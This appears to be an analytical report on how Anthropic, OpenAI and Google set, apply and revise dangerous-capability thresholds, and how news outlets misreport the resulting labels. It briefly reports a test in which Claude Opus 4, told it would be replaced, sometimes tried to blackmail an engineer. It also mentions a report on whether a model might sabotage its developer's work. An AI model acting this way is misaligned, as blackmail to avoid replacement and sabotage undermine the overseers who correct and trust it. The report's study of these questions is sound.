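Google settled the question within a few months of launching Deep Think. Anthropic has mostly failed to settle it for its own models, and attributes this to a "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

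A multiple-choice virology test checks for knowledge that a weapon-maker would need. As Google DeepMind notes in its Deep Think card, this kind of information is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore reassuring. A high score removes that reassurance but is little evidence that the model is dangerous, because the person using it still has to get materials and make delicate procedures work by hand.

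Many of the tests are also saturated, meaning that models score so well that testers learn little from further improvement. Anthropic counts a result on one virology test as notable if it matches the average expert's score of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. When Anthropic updated the software that runs this test, two older models swapped places. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but a test that can't rank two models is unlikely to show which side of a threshold one of them is on.

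Another test asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it increasingly doubts that the results show whether the designs would work in living cells. The automatic grading can pass a design that would never produce a working virus, and may reject an approach that would.

Expert judgement is the main alternative, and experts disagree. Three chemistry specialists rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help an attacker, on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert). Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The biology specialists gave it a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Decisions about CB-2 rely even more on this kind of evidence. MCNAIR's *Review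 of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on weaknesses that red-teamers had observed in the model, such as poor strategic judgement.

Once companies have applied stronger safeguards, they also have less reason to find out whether the model needed them. Anthropic writes that when the mitigations required at a threshold are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. For models that don't advance the frontier, it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials. This makes sense for the company, since the answer would not change the protections, but it leaves outsiders without a clearer answer about whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help persuade governments and other companies to act together, and it now concedes that its own uncertainty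 weakens the case.

### The trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps amateurs in a laboratory is to observe them working in one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, in which help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

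Google drew on preliminary results from what appears to be the same trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. It describes an experiment, run by Panoplia Laboratories with funding and coordination from the Frontier Model Forum, that compared novices who had access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. The internet-only group lets the researchers measure what the models add to what a search engine already offers. Random assignment matters because if the volunteers had picked their own tools, the more determined ones might have picked the AI, and the researchers could have mistaken determination for help from the model. Working in a physical laboratory tests tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people rarely write down and that a questionnaire can't measure.

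This result is relevant to the 2025 designations. OpenAI summarised its threshold in terms of a novice, Google's concerned a poorly resourced attacker, and Anthropic's concerned people with a basic technical background. The trial makes it somewhat more likely that the three models, all from the middle of that year, did not need their extra safeguards, at least to protect against beginners.

The result can't support a much stronger conclusion. "No significant difference" means the researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance, and with 153 people they could miss a fairly large effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group had 76 members, and that 8 people finished the tasks in the internet-only group and 16 in the AI group. The model would have doubled the success rate, yet the usual statistical test would not count the difference as significant. This makes rare successes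 hard to study, and novices are likely to succeed only rarely at a long laboratory procedure.

The trial also tested beginners, so it doesn't show how much a model helps someone with training. This matters because Anthropic thinks its less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise. Finally, the results became outdated quickly. When Hong and colleagues published their paper, Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6, three versions after Opus 4. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial and called its results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

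### How much a designation does reveal

These designations are still informative. A company that can clear some models but not others has learned something about the ones it could not clear, and companies don't apply their strongest safeguards to every model they make.

Another invented example shows how much a designation might raise the chance that a model is dangerous. In it, 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and the company's tests rule out danger for half of the harmless models but for none of the dangerous ones. The company therefore designates all 10 dangerous models and 45 of the 90 harmless ones. A reader who knew nothing about a model would put the chance that it is dangerous at 10 per cent. After learning that it had been designated, the reader should put the chance at 10 out of 55, or about 18 per cent, which still leaves the model more likely to be harmless.

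If the tests are so saturated that they clear only one harmless model in ten, the company designates 81 harmless models along with the 10 dangerous ones. Designation then raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 11, so it gives the reader almost no information.

Repeated failures to clear models seem to make the argument stronger. Anthropic has been unable to clear its leading models for well over a year, and in 2025 three companies reached the same position within three months. If five independent rounds of testing all failed to clear a model, and each was as good as the one in the first version of the example, the chance that the model is dangerous would rise from 10 per cent to about 78 per cent.

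The actual rounds are far from independent. Google and Anthropic both use a virology test from the same organisation, SecureBio, so a flaw in it would affect both. Each of Anthropic's designations also relies on the one before. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities partly because it is more capable than models that had already received this treatment, and it based its September decision about Opus 5.5 largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. It is valid to infer that if the company can't clear a model, it can't clear a more capable one either. But if the original suspicion about Opus 4 was mistaken, the later designations repeat the mistake.

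Since 2025, the models have become much more capable than Opus 4, so the chance that at least the latest ones have crossed the lower weapons threshold must be higher than it was for Opus 4. The evidence for this is the growth in ability shown in test results, and it would be just as strong if Anthropic had never used the term CB-1. The split among the chemistry specialists is more useful for judging Mythos 5.1 than the label is.

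Google cleared Deep Think, and OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra. Two resolved cases, in different fields and with opposite outcomes, are far too few to estimate how often precautionary designations prove correct. They do show that a company can use such a designation temporarily while it looks for better evidence, which is a reason to check what has happened since any designation was made.

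### Models without a designation

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model is safe because its developer has not designated it as crossing a risk threshold. For example, Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required an affirmative case on misalignment.

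Anthropic still published a Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6 because it did not want to rely only on its own uncertain assessments of whether the model had reached the threshold. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. On the day the report came out, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 system card's description of this promise from "all future models" to "all future frontier models" to make clear that it did not cover smaller models.

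The company was worried enough about Opus 4.6 to write a separate report on whether it might sabotage the company's work. Someone who checked only whether the model had crossed the threshold would have found that the answer was no, and might have missed this concern.

Anthropic also handled this doubt differently from how it handles doubt about weapons. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It had trouble ruling out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6, but judged that model to be below the threshold and took a precaution anyway. The practical difference may have been small, since the extra requirement was mainly a written argument about misalignment and Anthropic produced something close to one. But the two models received opposite labels, and a reader comparing them would wrongly conclude that the company had no serious doubts about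 research automation.

Two reviews from outside Anthropic were critical. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5. METR had access to some unpublished material when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at very low. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This doesn't establish that the risk was high, but readers had less reason for confidence than the words "very low" suggested.

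The doubt has grown since then. By August, Anthropic's best tests of automated research were saturated, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* found that the company rated the risk as low with noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the current threshold partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. In November, Mowshowitz reports, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. METR's estimate and the doubling may not measure quite the same thing, because research can speed up without the resulting models improving at the same rate. Even so, an estimate this close to a doubling, and possibly above it, is poor support for treating "not crossed" as a sign that the model is safe.

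A model can also score in the range of a threshold without receiving a designation. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training could plan and run covert influence campaigns. The scores fell within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons for doubt, but they resemble the reasons for doubt about biology tests, where Anthropic decided to err on the side of caution.

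People also use less capable models in dangerous ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, cyber operations and work on conventional weapons. The people responsible used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse involving Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Those models were newer, and Fable had launched with nearly all of biology blocked, so their near absence may reflect their safeguards and the short time they had been available. Such misuse can be serious even when it falls well short of the catastrophes these thresholds cover.

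## Can labels be compared between companies and over time?

The labels "ASL-3", "High" and "CCL reached" belong to different scales. They are most comparable for chemical and biological weapons, because all three companies worry about similar people doing similar things. Even there, the companies measure how much a model helps from different starting points and differ on how much harm counts. In cybersecurity the labels hardly correspond at all. Comparing labels over time is harder still, because companies rewrite their thresholds, sometimes between one model and the next.

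### The weapons thresholds side by side

ASL-3 refers to safeguards, so the table uses the threshold at which Anthropic applies them. It gives Anthropic's May 2025 wording of that threshold (CBRN-3) and its current wording (CB-1), next to the thresholds OpenAI and Google currently use.

| | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: CBRN-3 (2025) | Anthropic: CB-1 (2026) | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
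| Weapons | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Whose ability the model raises | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year | People with a basic technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | Online resources of 2023 | None stated for this threshold | A world without generative AI |
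| Amount of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No amount stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale", with no figure |
| Under doubt | Starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross | Acts as though the model has crossed | No general rule, but Anthropic has treated models as having crossed | Designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and protects it accordingly |
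| Safeguards | High-standard security, and High-standard protection against misuse before outside use | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved | Security Level 2+ recommended, and product safeguards with a safety case before outside use |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the user by education, while Google describes the user by resources. A trained microbiologist with little money fits Google's threshold but is not a novice under OpenAI's definition. A rich group of amateurs fits Anthropic's 2025 definition, which assumes the attackers have funding, but may have too much money for Google's. The outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro showed that the choice of user can determine the result.

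Whether a model reaches a risk threshold can also depend on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur has a 2 per cent chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, 3 per cent with the internet of 2023, and 4 per cent with everything available today except generative AI. A new model raises the chance to 8 per cent, which is four times the first baseline, about 2.7 times the second, and twice the third. If three companies each used a different one of these baselines and all set their threshold at a tripling, only the company with the 2021 baseline would find that the model had reached it.

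None of these companies states its threshold as a multiple like this, and old baselines are hard to recreate. Even if researchers keep AI away from a group of volunteers, the volunteers will still be using today's internet rather than the internet of 2021. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that its comparison with 2023 was "hard to make in practice".

The companies' definitions are least comparable in the harm row. OpenAI's figures describe the size of a disaster, whereas Google's threshold refers to expected harm, which also depends on how likely the disaster is. If a model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people, the attack is severe by OpenAI's definition, but the added expected harm is five deaths a year. Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could mean either that the expected harm itself must be severe or that any meaningful increase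 in the chance of a severe attack counts. Under the first reading, five deaths a year would probably fall short.

A member of GovAI's staff raises a related problem in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google's tracked level and its CCL for these weapons differ only in that one concerns "significant" harm and the other "severe" harm, and Google doesn't explain where significant harm becomes severe. Anthropic uses the strongest word, "catastrophic". Its examples of catastrophic risk, existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, would be far worse than thousands of deaths, but it doesn't say whether CB-1 requires damage on that scale.

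The labels also cover different weapons. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its main risk areas in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It prioritizes biological tests and also uses their results as indicators for chemical weapons, so a model can be labeled "High in biology and chemistry" mainly on biological evidence.

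Some of the detail needed for a closer comparison is private. In 2025 Anthropic kept a list of the specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive, which is understandable because it might guide an attacker. But outsiders who know only the published definitions can't work out whether a model that reached one company's threshold would reach another's.

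### Cybersecurity

| Company | Formal levels for cyberattacks | What the levels measure | Position of some 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | What the model can do, such as run whole attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: High. GPT-6 Astra: Critical |
| Google | An alert threshold and one CCL | How much expected harm the model's help would add | Gemini 3.1 Pro: alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
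| Anthropic | None in its Responsible Scaling Policy | | Claude Mythos 5: no label for cyberattacks |

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed "ongoing assessment". It thought such abilities might call for stronger safeguards, but that their usefulness to defenders might make a higher standard unnecessary. It left the threshold for a later version. Version 3.4 has four thresholds, but still none for cyberattacks.

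Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the strongest model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But anyone who ranked models by their cybersecurity labels would put it below Gemini 3.1 Pro, simply because Anthropic has no cybersecurity label.

OpenAI's and Google's levels are about the same danger, but their definitions don't support putting them on one scale, with the alert threshold at the bottom, High equal to the CCL, and Critical at the top. OpenAI can rate a model High because it automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, whether or not more harm follows. A model reaches Google's CCL only if its help adds expected harm on a severe scale, which also depends on how well people defend themselves. Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to offset some of the damage if such a model were stolen. The same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and below the CCL at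 Google without either company having made a mistake.

Google has only one CCL for cyberattacks, Cyber uplift level 1. If a Google model reached it, a reader couldn't tell from the label alone whether the model was closer to GPT-5.6 Sol or to Astra.

### When the definition moves

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think met Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro did not in November. Yet Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice biology tests, with a notable gain on questions about cloning experiments. The two models' scores did not differ significantly on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. The change in label therefore may not mean that the newer model was less dangerous.

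Google revised its framework between the two assessments. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest measures. Google considers the revised framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

Gemini 3 Pro may have been less useful to an attacker than Deep Think, despite its better scores. Google's specialists found that its answers were generally accurate but contained little that wasn't already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker would need. Most of the help they found was saved time, which Google judged too little to add expected harm on a severe scale. The experts who assessed Deep Think in August also estimated how much time it would save an attacker. The label could therefore have changed partly because Google changed how much weight it gives to a given time saving. To separate the two explanations,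 Google would have to grade both models against the same version of the threshold.

Google's next revision, in April 2026, changed the meaning of its labels in other ways. It kept the wording of the CCLs for weapons and cyberattacks, so "CCL reached" still describes the same abilities as in 2025. But it raised the recommended security for models that reach them from Level 2 to Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

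In another case, Google changed the name but kept almost the same description. It turned version 3.0's exploratory CCL for stealth and situational awareness into a tracked capability level in version 3.1. A model with these abilities would have reached a CCL in March 2026 but only a tracked level in May. The new name sounds milder, but the tracked level has firmer consequences because Google sets conditions for accepting its risk, which it did not do for the exploratory CCL.

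The meaning of OpenAI's "high" label has also changed. The company's earlier limit of "medium risk" applied to scores after safeguards, so it isn't directly comparable with its new willingness to release "high risk" models, although Fortune (2025) contrasted the two.

### Anthropic's revisions of 2026

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and logs the changes publicly. It calls the policy a living document and expects to revise it again.

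The May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-2, "to better track the threat model of concern". CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace scarce specialists. The closest threshold in 2025, CBRN-4, depended on whether the model could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the capability of a world-class state weapons programme.

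The revised version took effect on 26 May. Two weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and judged it to be below CB-2, though less clearly than previous models. If Anthropic assessed any of those models before 26 May, the definition changed between that assessment and the one for Mythos 5.

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. One way to reach the threshold is to double the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as achieving two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled rate multiplies it by 81. The July revision settled how the threshold applies when AI tools only prevent progress from slowing.

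Suppose AI tools keep progress at its past rate of ninefold a year, when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold. The tools have doubled the rate, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than it used to be. The company reasons that such a trend may continue as before, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

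The burden of proof has shifted too. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to discussing in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. "Below the threshold" was therefore a stronger claim in mid-2025 than it is now, even where the threshold has hardly changed.

### The case for rough equivalence

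The companies considered one another's frameworks when developing their own. OpenAI notes that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risk areas. METR found enough in common among twelve companies' policies to describe them by shared components. In 2025 Anthropic planned to share its private list of weapons-related abilities with the Frontier Model Forum and government AI safety institutes, which would let these groups make comparisons that the public can't.

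OpenAI and Google both have rules that depend on some comparison of different companies' models by ability. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google considers whether a competitor's public model is at the same CCL as its own.

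However, both companies would apply their own threshold to the rival's model, and neither proposes to rely on the rival's label. METR's comparison has a similar limit, because twelve policies can all contain capability thresholds but set them at different levels. Two of the policy versions METR compared, Anthropic's 2.2 and Google's 3.0, are also out of date.

The lower weapons thresholds are similar enough to support a modest conclusion. If OpenAI treats a model as High in biology, Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, or Google can't rule out that a model has reached its CCL, the developer takes seriously the possibility that the model could help people who aren't leading experts cause mass casualties. That is a good reason to ask each company about its safeguards, but it doesn't provide a basis for ranking the models.

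### Comparisons that hold

Labels are most comparable when they come from the same company, the same version of its framework and the same risk area. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and Astra as Critical, so readers can reasonably conclude that OpenAI found Astra more capable of cyberattacks.

Direct tests support that conclusion. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen parts of an existing benchmark during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a component of web browsers. In this test, Astra ran code of its choice much more often than Sol and needed far less output.

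Readers can also compare labels across versions of a framework if the definition hasn't changed. Google's CCLs for weapons and cyberattacks have the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.1, so findings from before and after April 2026 refer to the same level of ability, although the recommended security changed. Readers still have to check whether Google changed its tests.

OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that safety test scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The card also gives new scores for some older models, which are better for comparison with Astra's than the originals.

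A single evaluator's test results are better evidence for comparing companies' models than the companies' labels are. When FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four companies' models, it could compare their safeguards without deciding whether ASL-3 was equivalent to OpenAI's High standard. An evaluator could compare dangerous capabilities in the same way if the companies gave it versions of their models that rarely refuse and it allowed each model the same tools and number of attempts.

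### What a common scale would need

A common scale for capabilities would have to specify the user, the baseline and the amount of harm, with figures where possible. It would also need shared scenarios and tests, and a single rule for uncertain cases. Without that rule, a cautious company's models would look more dangerous than those of a company that waits for proof.

Companies have made more progress toward common scales for safeguards. Google and Anthropic both refer to RAND's scale for the security of model weights, but Google follows the goals of RAND's levels, not their lists of concrete measures, and added Level 2+ itself. OpenAI, like Anthropic, is working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks.

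Capabilities are harder to put on a shared scale. Publishing the test scenarios could help attackers, so someone whom competing companies trust would have to keep them secret. The tests would also become too easy as models improved, and whoever maintained them would have to replace them without changing what each level meant.

Anthropic instead favours having outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Under this plan, companies could keep their own thresholds while the same outside bodies judged all of them. That would be more flexible than a fixed scale, but the results would depend heavily on who the judges were.

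A permanent scale would also prevent companies from correcting thresholds that turn out to be poor, as Anthropic's 2023 threshold for models that can copy themselves did. A company could revise a threshold and still keep its labels comparable over time by grading its latest model against both the old and new versions and publishing both results. It wouldn't need an agreement with any competitor to do this.

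## How labels are misreported

Changing one or two words can make an accurate statement about a risk label false. The examples below come mainly from large news organisations and the companies themselves. Most concern the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI's statements about cybersecurity the following winter, and Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. A few small websites are cited only as examples of error. The examples were chosen because they show mistakes clearly, so they are not evidence of how common the mistakes are. Several of the articles get the same point right a few lines later.

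### "Reaching ASL-3"

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, Obsolete wrote that the company had announced "Claude 4 Opus reaching ASL-3". Anthropic had written in the model's system card that it would "deploy Claude Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 Standard". Deploying a model under a standard means putting protections in place, whereas "reaching" suggests that the model became more capable. Readers would conclude that Anthropic had measured Opus 4 and found it dangerous enough for level 3, but Anthropic had made no such finding. "Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections" is about as short and avoids the problem.

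Obsolete explained in its next sentence that Anthropic was acting as a precaution. This puzzled a reader of Obsolete's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader asked how Anthropic distinguished "the model reached ASL-3" from "treating the model as if it had reached ASL-3", and whether the difference meant that the company hadn't technically broken its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

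Since October 2024, ASL-3 has been a set of safeguards, so a model can reach the capability threshold that requires ASL-3, but not ASL-3 itself. The policy in force in May 2025 committed Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold when in doubt. Customers would see the same safeguards whether Anthropic knew the model had passed the threshold or was unsure, but the two cases differed in how free Anthropic was to remove the safeguards later.

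The reader also had a point about the promise. In 2023, "ASL-3" still referred to a class of models, and nobody had established that Opus 4 belonged to it. But the more specific version of the promise tied the deadline to test results, not a final verdict about the model. The precaution therefore gives Anthropic a technical defence against the charge that it broke the general promise, but that defence is much weaker for the specific version.

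### Precautions reported as findings

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered Opus 4 so powerful that it was classifying the model as "Level 3 on the company's four-point scale, meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'". The American Bazaar used similar wording but called the model "a level three risk". Both outlets presented the level as a rating of the model's danger, though Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed the stronger protections. An accurate version would be: "Anthropic can't rule out that Opus 4 needs stricter safeguards, so it is adding them."

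The reporters had some reason to write about danger. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company had tested how well Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that it performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search or earlier models. This is evidence of increased ability, but it doesn't settle whether the help was large enough to cross Anthropic's threshold. TIME's headline, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, is accurate because it reports what Anthropic did.

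Other outlets made the opposite mistake. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, and RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* reported that it "has not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls". Both phrases suggest that Anthropic had tested the model and found it below the threshold, when Anthropic had reached no conclusion either way. TechRepublic mostly corrected this impression by adding that the company couldn't rule out the danger. An accurate wording would have been "Anthropic doesn't yet know whether Opus 4 has passed the threshold".

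In February 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this kind of mistake about his own company's product. He posted that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". His post left out the uncertainty in the system card, where OpenAI said that it was "treating" the model as High but did not have "definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold".

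Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, an article for Fortune, quoted Altman's post and explained that OpenAI believed the model could "meaningfully enable real-world cyber harm", which was a natural reading of the post. Goldman reported a lack of definitive evidence only for the claim that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Fortune's readers could therefore think that OpenAI was sure the model was High and unsure only how far its abilities went beyond that, when OpenAI was unsure whether the model was High at all.

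### From "capability" to "risk"

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in newer AI models* quotes a blog post of 10 December 2025 in which OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability". "As though" marks this as a planning assumption, and "capability" refers only to what a model could do.

News organisations dropped one or both of these qualifications within hours. Coulton's brief Bloomberg item, *OpenAI* (2025), kept "as though" in the headline but described the models as posing a "high" risk. Reuters' *OpenAI warns new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* (2025) dropped the planning assumption as well, though the article said "could pose". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) turned the assumption into a forecast. The error also appeared in an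 incident database run by the OECD, an international organisation that advises governments. The entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), omits the quotation marks around "High" and capitalises almost every word, so readers can't tell that "High" is the name of a category.

OpenAI warned that its models might help people attack other systems. The ABA Journal quoted OpenAI accurately, but opened its article by saying that new versions of ChatGPT "could be at risk for cybersecurity breaches", which presents ChatGPT as a possible target of attacks.

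Axios paraphrased OpenAI as expecting its models to reach High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI had said it was planning for that possibility. Its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High, according to its system card. OpenAI did treat that model's successor as High, so Axios' forecast was more accurate than its paraphrase.

When journalists change "high capability" to "high risk", they also make the model's release look reckless, however well the company has protected it. Reuters could have avoided both errors in a headline of the same length: "OpenAI plans for models with 'high' cybersecurity capability."

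OpenAI is partly responsible for this confusion because its first framework did grade risk. The mistake does less harm in some cases. For example, the OECD's monitor filed the story as a "hazard", meaning that harm was plausible but had not yet happened. That classification was based on how people might misuse the models, so it would have been the same if the headline had said "capability".

### Labels reported as safety certificates

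AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*, an account of the October 2024 revision, says that "All current Claude models sit at ASL-2, meaning they meet baseline safety". In the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that the ASL-2 standards "provide a baseline level of safe deployment and model security". The website applied "baseline" to the models themselves, so a description of the protections reads as if the models had passed a safety inspection.

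ASL-2 meant only that Anthropic had judged the models to be far enough below its thresholds for catastrophic harm to need no more than its ordinary protections. A model can qualify for ASL-2 and still give bad medical advice. "Anthropic runs all current Claude models under its ASL-2 safeguards" is more accurate.

The website EgoistAI says that deployment under ASL-2 "tells you something about Anthropic's confidence in its safety profile". This is partly right, since ASL-2 did reflect confidence that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities, but not that it would behave well. It would be more accurate to say that deployment under ASL-2 means Anthropic saw no need for ASL-3.

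Coverage of Opus 4 could easily lead readers to confuse dangerous abilities with bad behaviour. In one test set at a fictional company, the model was given information that it would soon be replaced, and it sometimes tried to blackmail an engineer to prevent this. News reports put this test next to the announcement of ASL-3. Axios explained that Level 3 was largely about weapons. RTTNews also gave weapons as the main reason for ASL-3, but later reported that Anthropic said the behaviour underscored "the importance of robust safeguards". Readers could easily assume that ASL-3 was one of the safeguards against blackmail.

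Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 deployment measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN" weapons. So even if those measures had worked perfectly, they would have done nothing to stop the model from blackmailing someone.

### Labels reported as bans or permissions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Yet Nopex, a small website, said the reason was that the model had "triggered the ASL-4 threshold internally", and Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Anthropic's Decision to Withhold Mythos Reveals About Frontier Lab Governance* called the decision "grounded in its ASL-4 safety protocols".

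The websites described a rule that didn't exist. Anthropic had stopped numbering its thresholds that February, and it had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, its main concern about this model. Nopex was right that Anthropic held the model back because of what it could do, but the company made that choice itself. Nopex could have written, almost as briefly, "Anthropic chose to withhold Claude Mythos over its hacking abilities."

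Anthropic's formal policy didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so the public's protection depended on the judgement of the people in charge. That is less reassuring than the false account, in which the release was blocked by an ASL-4 threshold, a rule that readers could expect to stop the next model like it too. To anyone who believed the false account, Anthropic would also have seemed to break its own ban two months later, when it released a Mythos-class model to the public with new safeguards.

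EgoistAI makes the corresponding mistake about permission. It says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows "what evaluations [a model] passed before being deployed", as if a model had to pass an exam before release. This metaphor is confusing for dangerous capabilities, because a model that does well on a test of weapons knowledge gives its developer more reason to worry.

Anthropic also did not have a fixed set of exams. According to its changelog, in October 2024 it replaced prespecified evaluations with an overall argument that a model was far enough below the thresholds. Under the May 2025 rules, Anthropic could also sell a model above a threshold if the required safeguards were in place and further testing showed that the model didn't need stronger ones. EgoistAI could have written that the system card shows "what evaluations Anthropic ran before release".

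Knowing a model's capability label doesn't tell you much about who can use it. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and made it available to paying ChatGPT users at launch. It delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and kept some sensitive cybersecurity uses for vetted professionals. OpenAI's rule is that it won't release a model it treats as High until safeguards are in place. Goldman described this rule correctly, apart from the word "risk".

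### Labels reported as rungs of a ladder

Within days of each other, RTTNews called ASL-3 Anthropic's "highest-tier safety protocol" and Axios placed it third on a scale of four. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote of "ruling out the need for even more advanced protections", so ASL-3 was not the highest tier. The scale also had more than four levels, since the table in the 2023 policy had five rows and the last, "ASL-5+", was open-ended. RTTNews could have called ASL-3 "the strictest safety protocol Anthropic has used so far".

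A more basic mistake is to treat the labels as a single ladder that models climb. Anthropic's thresholds covered different dangers and could call for different combinations of safeguards. But the company's own language encouraged the mistake. Its 2025 policy described a capability threshold as a trigger for moving from "an ASL-N Standard to an ASL-N+1 Standard", which sounds like climbing a rung. The policy added that a model might skip a level or need an upgrade to only one of its two standards, but few journalists on a deadline will include that qualification.

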